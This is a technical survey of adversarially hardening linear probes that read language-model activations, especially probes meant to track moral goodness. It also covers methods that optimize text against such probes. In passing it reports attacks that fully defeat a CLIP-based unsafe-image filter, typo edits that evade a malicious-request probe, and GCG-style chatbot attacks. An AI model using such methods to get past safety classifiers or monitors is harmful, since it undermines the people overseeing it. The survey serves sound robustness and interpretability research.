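
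Adversarial training therefore minimizes the average of

log(1 + exp( ε‖w‖∗ − y(w·h + b) ))

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this for an L∞ budget, where ‖w‖∗ is the sum of the absolute weights. It resembles adding the usual penalty on large weights to the loss, and *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) proves upper and lower bounds that support this comparison. But Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the penalty here is inside the loss, so it fades once the probe classifies an example by a wide margin. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) describes this difference geometrically, with adversarial training shifting the data relative to the loss and a penalty on squared weights rescaling the loss.

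### What each perturbation set favors

Dividing an example's margin by ‖w‖∗ gives the size of the smallest change that can flip the probe's answer. The most robust probe is the one that makes this number as large as possible for its weakest example. For instance, the comforting and mocking phrases of the first toy example had activations (2, 1) and (−1, −0.5). Suppose that, across many texts, the first number has a standard deviation of 1 and the second a standard deviation of 0.5. The most robust direction for telling the two phrases apart then depends on how we measure changes:

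| Permitted changes | What ‖w‖∗ measures | Most robust direction |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Length of w | (0.89, 0.45) |
| L∞ | Sum of the absolute weights | (1, 0) |
| Covariance-scaled | Standard deviation of the score | (0.45, 0.89) |

With an L2 budget, the best direction runs along the straight line between the two activations. For larger datasets, *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) identifies the most robust linear separator as the max-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between the classes.

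An L∞ budget favors probes that use few coordinates. If w has length 1 in 2,048 dimensions, its absolute weights sum to 1 when one coordinate carries all the weight and to about 45 when all coordinates share it equally. Tsipras and colleagues found this effect in a linear classifier for two handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training kept only a few strongly correlated ones. In that classifier, each coordinate is a pixel, but a coordinate of an activation needn't correspond to anything meaningful. Rotating the axes of activation space would change the L∞ penalty but not the L2 penalty, so an L∞-hardened probe partly reflects an arbitrary choice of axes.

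A covariance-scaled budget requires √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ ε, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. It allows larger changes in directions in which activations normally vary more, and its dual norm is √(wᵀΣw). This sounds like the most realistic choice, but it may not harden the probe at all. In the normally distributed case that Ilyas and colleagues analyzed, the share of examples that a probe (with b = 0) still classifies correctly under attack is

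Φ( w·μ / √(wᵀΣw) − ε )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same w maximizes this share for every ε, including zero, so the most accurate ordinary probe is already the most robust one. An L2 budget, by contrast, turns the direction toward μ, the line between the class averages.

### When hardening has little effect, or too much

Even adversarial training with an L2 budget may barely change a probe trained on few examples, such as Reblitz-Richardson's. When a linear probe can separate its training data perfectly, ordinary gradient descent slowly moves it toward the max-margin direction, which is also the direction most robust to L2 perturbations.

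For linear regression, the overlap can be exact. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) proves that, in models with more dimensions than examples, the weight vector with the smallest dual norm among those that fit every training label is also a solution of adversarial training if the budget is below a threshold. In the paper's experiments, this threshold rose with the ratio of dimensions to examples, which is 32 for Reblitz-Richardson's probes. The theorem doesn't cover classification, but it suggests measuring the angle between the ordinary and hardened directions before interpreting any difference in the optimized texts.

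Training with too large a budget makes the probe useless. The two phrases in the example are 3.35 apart, so no linear probe can classify both correctly under every L2 change of size ε once ε exceeds half that distance, about 1.68. With ε = 2, any nonzero w gives a higher average loss than w = 0, so training shrinks the weights to zero and the probe gives every text the same score. Goodfellow and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they trained networks against changes to the final hidden layer, which feeds only into a linear classifier. Those networks tended to underfit.

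### The language model's part of the gradient

A linear probe has the same gradient, w, everywhere in activation space. Adversarial training replaces w with another fixed vector, w′, which can differ from w only in length and direction. Length doesn't affect which of two texts scores higher, so apart from step-size effects, any change in the optimized texts must come from the change in direction.

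Adversarially training a linear probe changes its weights from w to w′, so the gradient used to search over text changes from J(x)ᵀw to J(x)ᵀw′. J(x), the Jacobian of the language model's activations, stays the same, whereas adversarial training in the vision experiments changed every layer and therefore J. Training the probe can only combine the rows of J differently. If every combination that predicts the label gives a disorderly gradient, adversarially training the probe won't produce an orderly one.

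The adversary can alter the model's input instead of the activation. A small input change δ moves the score by approximately (J(x)ᵀw)·δ, so the penalty becomes ε‖J(x)ᵀw‖∗. Hardening then reduces the probe's weight on the directions in which small input changes move the activation most. If those directions also carry information about the label, accuracy falls.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, tested this kind of hardening on four models that answer questions about images. Their probes read frozen activations and predict whether the model's answer is correct. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 but could not change the answer's text. The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC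 of 0.5.

For one model and question set, a lightly hardened probe had an AUROC of 0.865 on unaltered images and 0.061 under attack. The most robust version reached 0.385 under attack, but only 0.629 on unaltered images. Before the experiment, the researchers had decided that a probe must score above 0.55 under attack and do better on unaltered images than a guess based on the answer's wording. No probe met both requirements in any of the 12 combinations of model and question set. The closest scored 0.755 on unaltered images and 0.536 under attack. Khanmohammadi and colleagues explain that a probe cannot change the representation it reads, so it can become robust only by ignoring the directions that the attack changes.

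This is the most direct evidence about hardening a probe alone, but it concerns correctness rather than morality. An attacker can also control pixels more finely than words, so a moral probe attacked only through changes in wording might lose less accuracy.

### A linear score has no maximum

Moving an activation a distance t along the probe direction gives

s(h + t·w/‖w‖₂) = s(h) + t‖w‖₂

which grows without limit as t grows. No activation is the "most good" one according to a linear probe, and hardening can't change that, because w′ has the same property. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the consequence with a linear digit classifier and images of pure random noise. It assigned 59.8 percent of them to some digit with a probability above one half, and its average confidence in these cases was 70.8 percent.

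There are only finitely many texts of a given length, so a highest-scoring text exists, but which text it is depends on the activations the language model can produce. If the probe reads activations scaled to the same length R, the score can't exceed R‖w‖₂ + b. Reaching that limit requires an activation that points exactly along w, and perhaps no text produces one. If the probe averages over tokens, as Reblitz-Richardson's probes do, the score of a text is the average of its tokens' scores. A search might then repeat whatever phrase scores best. A fluency constraint would rule this out, but the result would then also depend on the constraint.

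### Four ways to harden

Researchers can harden a linear probe, replace it with a nonlinear one and harden that, harden the language model and train an ordinary probe on it, or train the probe on altered text. The options differ in which part of the gradient they change:

| Option | Gradient with respect to the input | Can the score have a peak in activation space? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened linear probe | J(x)ᵀw′ | No |
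| Hardened nonlinear probe f | J(x)ᵀ∇f(h) | Yes |
| Ordinary linear probe on a hardened model | J′(x)ᵀw | No |
| Linear probe trained on altered text | J(x)ᵀw′ | No |

**A nonlinear probe** can respond differently in different regions. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a network with a hidden layer can give different training examples different scores while keeping its score constant near each one, which a linear classifier cannot do. *Feature Purification* (2020) describes data in which this matters. A linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, but small changes can fool any linear classifier, while a neural network can learn to resist much larger changes.

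A nonlinear probe's score can also have a peak. Goodfellow and colleagues tried radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose score is highest at a learned template and falls off with distance from it. An RBF network assigned none of the noise images to a digit. It still misclassified 55.4 percent of adversarial digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2 percent. But such a network recognizes little that differs from its templates. A moral probe of this kind would give its highest scores to texts that resemble its training sentences, so optimizing against it would reveal little about unfamiliar cases. A flexible probe may also compute distinctions that the language model doesn't make, and the gradient still passes through the unhardened J.

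**Hardening the model beneath the probe** has the best support from vision research. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50 image classifiers. They chose one coordinate of the last layer before the output and adjusted an image to raise it, which is the same as optimizing against a linear probe with a single nonzero weight. With the robust network, this produced easily recognizable features, and a given coordinate produced the same feature from different starting images. With the ordinary network, the results usually looked meaningless. Hardening the network was enough to make the images recognizable, even though the probe had not been trained at all.

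Image-text models show the same pattern. CLIP's score for how well an image matches a description is linear in the image's normalized vector, with the description's vector as the weights. To obtain recognizable gradients, *CLIPAG* (2023) adversarially trains CLIP's image encoder and keeps the text encoder frozen. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) finds that optimizing an image toward a description produces a recognizable picture with an adversarially trained image encoder but noise with an ordinary one.

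The second paper also attacks a widely used filter for sexual images, a small classifier trained on the activations of an ordinary CLIP model. The filter catches 99.6 percent of unsafe images, but none after an attack that uses the gradients of the whole system. Nobody had hardened this classifier, so the result shows that ordinary activations are vulnerable but doesn't show how much hardening could help. Activations from image generators are also vulnerable. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reexamines a classifier on frozen diffusion features with a reported robust accuracy of 46.0 percent. An attack that averaged over the classifier's randomness reduced this to 17.3 percent. The paper also tests a linear probe on such features and concludes that they still need robust training.

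A hardened model doesn't make every probe on it robust. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) proves that a linear classifier's answer cannot change if its margin is larger than the effect of the permitted input changes on the representation. Hardening the model reduces that effect, but the margin still depends on w. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, measured how much w matters. They froze the layers of robust image classifiers and retrained only the final linear layer on unaltered images. These are the results for CIFAR-10, in percent:

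| L2 training budget | Unaltered images, original layer | Unaltered images, retrained layer | Under attack, original layer | Under attack, retrained layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.34 | 88.78 | 68.30 | 67.16 |
| 1 | 80.14 | 82.53 | 51.44 | 46.77 |
| 3 | 59.25 | 67.69 | 22.85 | 8.71 |

An ordinary linear layer kept almost all the robustness when the budget was small, but with a larger budget it recovered fragile predictive information that the original layer had not used. A moral probe on a strongly hardened language model might do the same, so researchers may need to harden both the model and the probe.

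Theoretical work also supports adversarially training the model first. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyzes simplified transformers that learn a new classification task from examples in their input. After adversarial pretraining, sufficiently deep ones approach the best possible robustness on new tasks without further adversarial training. Ordinary pretraining can't achieve this, even with unlimited tasks and examples. The proof assumes linear attention and normally distributed data, so it is only weak evidence about real language models.

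One drawback of hardening the model is that it produces a different model. A readable text optimized through J′ would show what a probe picks out in the hardened model, which may not represent morality in the same way as the original. The result also depends on where the adversary attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when the adversary altered hidden activations, training made unbounded activations very large, so a change of fixed size had little effect. Researchers who use latent adversarial training, which attacks a language model's activations, would have to check for this.

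### Training on altered text

The remaining option is to keep the language model frozen and retrain the probe on texts with changed wording. The perturbation set then consists of real texts, so the probe trains only on activations the model can produce.

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, did this with ordinary typing errors. Their linear probe uses one activation of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of a user's message to flag malicious requests. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless messages. It caught 97.4 percent of malicious messages as written, but only 85.4 percent after an average of 3.3 small edits, such as a mistyped letter or a missing question mark. The detection rate of a small neural network using the same activation fell by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the linear probe.

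They then retrained the linear probe on messages with random combinations of such edits. It caught 93.84 percent of the edited messages, recovering about 70 percent of the loss, and its performance on clean messages barely changed. The edits were random rather than chosen to do the most damage, so this is weaker than adversarial training. The result covers only detection rates, so it doesn't show whether the probe's direction came closer to the intended concept.

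A true adversary for text has to search through words. Early methods made this easier by changing word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a model's input. The most damaging change to an embedding usually produces a vector that matches no word, so people can't read the result. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, therefore allowed only combinations of directions toward existing words. Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, kept only the largest changes and moved each of the affected words toward a single neighbor.

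On movie reviews, Barham and Feizi's altered texts stayed closer to normal language than those of Sato and colleagues. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, was 117.9 for the original reviews, 119.0 for Barham and Feizi's versions, and 123.9 for those of Sato and colleagues. Both methods trained the whole classifier and mainly aimed to make the alterations interpretable without losing accuracy. Barham and Feizi also warn that changing words can reverse the correct label, which is the same problem as replacing "comforting" with "mocking".

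Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, compared several kinds of alteration on reward models, among other systems. They trained the language model together with a linear layer that outputs the score, so their results combine hardening the model with hardening the probe. Each attack on wording edited a response that people had rejected, for up to 512 steps, until it outscored the preferred one. In a separate test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a preferred response and checked whether the score rose. These are the success rates of the attacks, in percent, so lower is better:

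| Alterations used in training | Typo-like edits | Gradient-guided token swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Typo-like edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Changes to embeddings | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 |
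| All except paraphrases | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

Accuracy on unaltered responses hardly changed, but the reward model became robust mainly to alterations similar to those used in training. Replacing words with others that fit the context succeeded at least 96 percent of the time against every version of the reward model. Some of these successes may not be the model's mistakes, since hundreds of plausible replacements can change a response's meaning.

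Paraphrasing a case is the change least likely to affect its morality, so paraphrases are an obvious choice for adversarially training a moral probe. In this comparison, training on paraphrases lowered the attacks' success rates by at most 1.3 points, although the attacks on wording needed about 25 to 30 percent more steps.

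## Can hardening change which concept a probe picks out?

Adversarial training can turn a linear probe almost perpendicular to its original direction, even when the original probe classified unaltered text almost perfectly. Whether this brings the probe closer to goodness depends on which features of a text the adversary can easily change. An example with two features shows why.

### From consent to tone

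Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. One measures tone and is higher for warmer wording. The other measures consent and is higher when the people affected have agreed to the act. Acceptable texts average 1 on tone and 0.3 on consent, and unacceptable texts average −1 and −0.3. Within each group, tone and consent are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1.

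The most accurate probe weights each number by its average divided by its variance, so tone gets a weight of 1 and consent gets 0.3/0.01 = 30. This probe classifies 99.9 percent of texts correctly and relies almost entirely on consent.

Now let an adversary shift each number by up to 0.5, which is an L∞ budget. The shifts can lower the average tone of acceptable texts from 1 to 0.5, which is still above zero. But they can lower average consent from 0.3 to −0.2, which is on the unacceptable side. The share of texts that a probe with weights w still classifies correctly is

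Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / √(wᵀΣw) )

where μ is (1, 0.3), Σ contains the variances, ε is the budget and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. At a budget of 0.5, any weight on consent reduces this share, so the hardened probe has weights (1, 0). The cosine between its direction and the ordinary probe's is 0.03, an angle of 88 degrees. Hardening has replaced a consent probe with a tone probe.

The result depends heavily on the budget used in training (accuracies in percent):

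| Training budget | Weights on tone and consent | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Accuracy under shifts of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | (1, 30) | 99.9 | 4.1 |
| 0.2 | (1, 12.5) | 99.8 | 10.6 |
| 0.29 | (1, 1.4) | 92.1 | 58.6 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | 84.1 | 69.1 |

When the adversary's budget is 0.2, the probe still relies mostly on consent. At 0.3 it stops using consent completely, because the adversary can then erase the average difference between the groups.

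The calculation doesn't depend on what the two numbers measure. Suppose the large, noisy number measured whether anyone gets hurt, and the small, reliable one measured a habit of the annotators, such as ending acceptable descriptions with a period. Hardening would then make the probe ignore the punctuation and rely on harm. The probe would be a better measure of goodness, even though its accuracy fell by 16 points. Hardening keeps the feature with the larger gap between the groups, whether or not that feature is related to goodness.

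An L2 budget of 0.5 gives weights of (1, 0.73), so the probe keeps some sensitivity to consent but still shifts mostly to tone. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found a similar effect in linear regression. They distinguished core features, which determine the answer, from spurious features, which are only correlated with it. Training against L2 changes increased reliance on spurious features, because an attacker must then divide a limited budget among more features. An L∞ attacker can shift every feature by the full budget at once, so L∞ training favored spurious features only when they had a larger scale than the core features, as tone does in the example.

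Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained image classifiers for reliance on backgrounds. One test used pictures of land birds and water birds. In the training set, 95 percent of the pictures had a background that matched the bird. They froze each network and trained only a new linear layer on these pictures, which amounts to training an ordinary probe on a hardened model. Accuracy always fell when the background didn't match the bird. The drop was larger than for an ordinary network in all ten networks trained with L2 budgets and in six of the ten trained with L∞ budgets. Hardening the model can therefore also make a probe rely more on the wrong feature.

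### The equal-label assumption

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, state explicitly the assumption that lets adversarial training copy an example's label to its whole perturbation set. If O(x) is the label that people would give to an input x, it requires

O(x + δ) = O(x) for every permitted change δ

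For moral text, this can fail when a single word changes, as in "The surgeon removed the kidney with consent" and "The surgeon removed the kidney without consent". In the two-feature example, a typical pair like this has consent values of 0.3 and −0.3 and the same tone. Shifts of 0.5 let the adversary move either sentence anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2, so training labels the same activations both acceptable and unacceptable. The probe can reduce this conflict only by giving consent less weight.

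If the training data contain only the "with" sentence, no labels conflict. An adversary allowed to swap words for others with similar embeddings might change "with" to "without", and training would still label the result acceptable. The probe would then learn that consent doesn't matter, and its accuracy on similar held-out data might not fall.

A smaller budget doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A long paraphrase of the "with" sentence may produce an activation further from the original than the "without" sentence does. A budget large enough to cover the paraphrase then also covers the change in meaning, while a smaller one leaves the probe vulnerable to rewording. Avoiding this would require a measure of distance that always puts texts with the same label closer together than texts with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving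 the classification task, because anyone who had the measure and one labelled example of each class could classify every other input perfectly by finding the nearest example.

### Classifiers that miss real changes

Tramèr and colleagues tested the consequences on handwritten digits. They altered 100 test images so that each moved toward a digit of another class, without shifting any pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and asked 40 people to classify digits. For 21 of the images, at least 70 percent of the people agreed on a new digit. An ordinary network gave the new answer on 33 percent of those 21 images, while a network adversarially trained against changes of up to 0.3 gave it on none. The number of images is small, but networks trained against larger changes did progressively worse.

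Another network was mathematically proven to keep at least 87 percent accuracy on the test set under any change of up to 0.4. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, and people saw a different digit in 88 percent of them. The network agreed with people on only 12 percent of the edited images. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep its original answer, which was often wrong after the edit.

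Such a network can still do well on ordinary test images, because the dataset's digits are neat and centered, with few ambiguous cases. It can rely on patterns that Tramèr and colleagues call overly robust features. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in this dataset, even after large changes to the image, but it is weak evidence of an 8 in general. Warm tone could be an overly robust feature of a moral dataset that has few kindly worded descriptions of wrongdoing.

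Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found the same problem in text. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A synonym attack replaces words with similar ones and succeeds if the model's answer changes. An antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the answer stays the same. These are the results for BERT, an older language model, in percent:

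| Training | Accuracy on unaltered text | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| Conventional adversarial training | 84.4 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| Random synonym swaps | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| Balanced training | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 |

Training on random synonym swaps protected the model best against synonym attacks but made it miss more changes in meaning. In RoBERTa, a related model, the antonym attack's success rate rose from 55.9 to 67.2 percent. Conventional adversarial training hardly changed that rate in either model, so hardening doesn't always have this effect.

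As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose balanced training, which pulls the model's representation of a text toward that of its synonym version and pushes it away from that of its antonym version. This made both attacks less successful than against the ordinary model, though it protected less well against synonyms than the random swaps did. The equivalent for a moral probe would be to train it on paraphrases that keep the original label and on pairs that get opposite labels, such as "with consent" and "without consent".

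### Does goodness have an attack set or correct labels?

The broader objection, raised in response to Davis's essay, is that goodness has neither a defined set of attacks nor correct labels. If the attacker is a highly capable AI system looking for any situation that scores well, no list of permitted changes will cover everything it might find. Copying labels from nearby examples fails for the reasons above. Asking people to label each new case is slow and expensive, and they may also mislabel adversarial cases, as they did with Gaziv and colleagues' altered photographs.

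Balanced training partly answers the objection about labels. Chen and colleagues used a dictionary of antonyms to supply the changes that should matter, so they didn't ask people to label each altered text. Researchers could write similar rules for moral text, such as a rule that removing a patient's consent makes an operation wrong. But such rules have exceptions, since surgeons may operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency. Even antonyms are unreliable. Chen and colleagues point out that changing "great" weather to "bad" weather may not affect the answer if the conclusion depends on another part of the sentence.

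Some tests don't need correct labels. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, discuss how to tell whether a probe has found a model's beliefs. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent set of beliefs can't include both that it is even and that it is odd. Similarly, a moral probe should give a dilemma and its paraphrase the same verdict, even if people disagree about the right verdict. But this test is too weak to identify goodness. Herrmann and Levinstein note that "believed by most Westerners" can pass similar tests for truth, and "approved of by most Westerners" could pass this one.

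The objection about attacks is strongest when a powerful search optimizes the probe's score. A probe that researchers use only to study a model can be robust in a more limited way, for example to paraphrase and changes of tone, and they can test this directly. They would still have to show that the probe responds to changes in moral content.

### How adversarial training reorganized refusal

Some evidence suggests that hardening a language model reorganizes its representation of refusal, the tendency to decline harmful requests. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of the chat model Llama 2 7B. One had only its original safety training. The second was trained further against changes to its word embeddings, and the third had latent adversarial training, with changes to the activations at its fourth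 layer.

For each version, Abbas and colleagues paired harmful instructions with harmless ones and subtracted one activation from the other. They then used singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation in these differences. These are the shares for the two largest directions, in percent:

| Version | Largest direction | Second-largest direction |
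|---|---|---|
| Original safety training | 49.4 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 43.8 | 4.8 |
| Latent adversarial training | About 54 | About 20 |

In the original model, one direction stood out and the rest of the variation was spread over many others. Latent adversarial training made a second direction important, and the two together accounted for about three quarters of the variation. Adversarial training on the embeddings changed this structure little, so the effect seems to depend on where the adversary attacks.

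The second direction might be a part of refusal that the original model represented less clearly, or it might be something new. Abbas and colleagues are uncertain what the directions mean. The pairs also differed in much more than harmfulness. One harmful instruction was to write a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, while a harmless one was to give three tips for staying healthy, so some of the variation may reflect subject matter. The experiment covers only one model, and it shows that hardening can change the geometry under a probe, but not whether the concept has changed.

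### Repair or replacement

When hardening changes a moral probe's direction, the change can be read in two ways. On the repair reading, the ordinary probe was a poor estimate of goodness, and hardening removed some of the error. On the replacement reading, the hardened probe tracks a different property that happens to correlate with the labels. The two readings can both be partly right, since hardening might remove a probe's sensitivity to punctuation, which is an artifact, and also its sensitivity to consent, which is morally relevant.

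The angle between the two directions doesn't show whether the concept has changed. In the two-feature example, it is 88 degrees whether the lost feature is consent or punctuation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) explains that a probe's weights also differ from the pattern of activation that accompanies a high score. This pattern is proportional to Σₕw, where Σₕ is the covariance of all the activations, including the differences between the two groups. In the example, it points along (1, 0.3) for the ordinary probe and (1, 0.15) for the hardened one, about 8 degrees apart. The probes can therefore look similar on natural texts, where warm tone and consent usually go together. A search that could move activations freely would follow the weights instead, toward extreme consent with one probe and extreme warmth with the other.

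**Held-out contrasts** are pairs of texts that differ in one property and are not used in training. If hardening repaired the probe, the probe should respond to consent, honesty and harm at least as well as before, and less to tone or punctuation. If hardening replaced consent with tone, the probe will give the two kidney sentences the same score. The contrasts must differ in kind from the training examples, because Tamber and colleagues found that reward models mostly became robust only to alterations like those they had trained on.

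Research on truth probes shows that a new contrast can reveal failures that earlier tests missed. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that classified statements of common facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France", with more than 80 percent accuracy. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy dropped to between 40 and 60 percent, even though the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. They also ask for uniformity, meaning that the same way of reading the activations works across subjects. By that standard, a repaired moral probe should handle consent in lending and friendship as well as in surgery.

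Having readers judge the cases where the probes disagree uses their time efficiently, because cases where the probes agree can't favor either one. In the two-feature example, the probes disagree on about 16 percent of natural texts, and the original labels match the ordinary probe on more than 99 percent of these. This is strong evidence against repair if the labels are sound, but if they contain an artifact such as the punctuation habit, the comparison merely favors the probe that learned it. Fresh readers should therefore judge the cases without seeing the original labels or the scores, and the texts should include some in which tone and conduct conflict. If hardening repaired the probe, we would expect readers to mostly agree with the hardened one.

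Causal interventions test whether the model uses what the probe detects. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, a 2026 paper, traced the components behind a probe's score. Removing the components that fed only into the probe made its score collapse but rarely changed the model's output. So a hardened probe might be accurate and robust but still read information that plays little part in the model's moral judgments.

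Sadeghi and Becker's steering results are relevant to L2 hardening in particular. They compared directions of the form

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Σ is the covariance within the classes and Δμ is the difference between their averages. A small λ gives a direction close to the most accurate probe, and a large one gives a direction close to Δμ. For two normally distributed classes with the same covariance, L2 hardening also produces a direction of this form, and λ grows with the budget.

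They tested these directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the strength of each intervention so that all had the same small effect on the model's predictions for unrelated text. For both concepts in every model, the best steering direction was closer to Δμ than the best probing direction was. The same difference appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A moderately L2-hardened moral probe might therefore steer a model better than an ordinary one, which would look as if hardening had repaired the probe.

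But better steering doesn't show that the direction represents goodness. The difference between the averages includes everything that distinguishes acceptable texts from unacceptable ones, and in the two-feature example it is mostly tone. Adding this difference to a model's activations could make verdicts more favorable just by making the text seem warmer. Liga and colleagues similarly found that directions from pairs about prudence and etiquette shifted moral verdicts.

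Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes a stricter test. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the pattern can in principle be wrong about a particular input. To test for use, researchers reduce the information about the property while keeping the predictions of probes for other properties nearly the same. The model's output should then get worse in the expected way. To test for misrepresentation, they take a case that the model gets wrong, correct the activation and check whether the output improves.

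Suppose a model condemns someone who exposed fraud at a popular charity. Researchers could raise the hardened probe's score while holding fixed the scores of separate probes for tone, approval and good fortune. If the model's verdict improves, and similar changes work in other cases, this would be evidence that hardening repaired the probe. If the verdict changes only when the tone score is also allowed to change, the hardened probe has probably come to track tone.

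Philosophers disagree about the last of Harding's criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, because representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for beliefs, since anything that represents truth could assign a claim the wrong truth value. But they also require that the model use the representation, so the main causal test doesn't depend on this dispute.

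Even careful interventions may not give an answer. Harding points out that when two properties are correlated in a model's training data, it may be impossible to change the information about one without changing the other. In that case, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. This may be true of being good and being well spoken of if a model has never separated them, and hardening a probe on its activations can't change that.

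## Would text optimized against a hardened moral probe be readable and recognizably good?

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that hardens a moral probe and then searches for the highest-scoring text. Related experiments suggest that such a search could produce readable text, mostly because researchers can constrain the search or have a language model write the candidates. These experiments give less reason to think that hardening the probe would make the text more readable, and very little basis for predicting whether the text would describe good conduct.

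### Why text is harder to optimize than an image

A search over text replaces whole tokens, so the gradient is a less reliable guide than it is for images. The gradient gives the effect of moving a token's embedding a tiny distance, but the replacement's embedding is usually much further away.

Let E_a be the embedding of the current token, E_b that of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at that position. The estimate is

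change in score ≈ g · (E_b − E_a)

As a toy example, suppose the score changes by 3u − 4u² when the embedding moves a fraction u of the way from the old token to the new one. The slope at u = 0 is 3, so the estimated gain is 3. But moving all the way to the new token, at u = 1, lowers the score by 1.

Running the model on every possible replacement would avoid this error but take too much computation. Google's Gemma 2 models have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a ten-token text has about 2.56 million single replacements. Searches therefore use the gradient to shortlist replacements, then run the model on a sample from the shortlist.

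In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) measured how good these shortlists are when searching for texts that strongly activate individual sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. A token low on the shortlist was almost as likely to raise the activation as one near the top, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the top. The gradient also ranked many useful tokens too low, especially punctuation and formatting.

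### A search with a fluency constraint

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, developed one of the first searches of this kind to produce fairly fluent text. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), extends greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a 2023 method for attacking chatbots. EPO looks for a text t that maximizes

L(t) = f(t) − λ · C(t), where C(t) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

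Here f is the score to raise, which would be w·h + b for a moral probe, and λ sets the strength of the fluency constraint. C is the cross-entropy, which measures how improbable each of the n tokens is on average under a language model, given the tokens before it. Short passages of ordinary text had an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

Suppose a string of gibberish has a score of 4 and a cross-entropy of 9, while a readable sentence has a score of 2.5 and a cross-entropy of 4. With λ = 0.1, L is 3.1 for the gibberish and 2.1 for the sentence, so the search selects the gibberish. With λ = 1, the values are −5 and −1.5, so it selects the sentence. The choice switches at λ = 0.3.

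Nobody knows in advance which λ will give the most informative text, so EPO tries eight values from 0.1 to 10 at once:

1. Start with eight texts of 12 random tokens, one for each value of λ.
2. For each text, use the gradient of L to list the 512 most promising replacements at every position.
3. Make 32 variants of each text, each with one token replaced by a token from these lists.
4. Run the model on all 256 variants and compute their actual scores and cross-entropies.
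5. For each value of λ, keep the variant with the highest L.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all the texts but one and continue from it, to escape dead ends.

The method outputs texts ranging from high-scoring gibberish to more fluent text with lower scores. Keeping only one text and setting λ to zero turns it into GCG.

In one test, Thompson and colleagues searched for texts that would make Pythia-12B, an open language model, predict "dog" as the next token. They banned the word "dog" from the texts because the search otherwise tended to repeat it. One result was "canine not running is shown by 1. >The". A more fluent one began "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle". A reader can tell that both relate to animals, but neither describes a dog.

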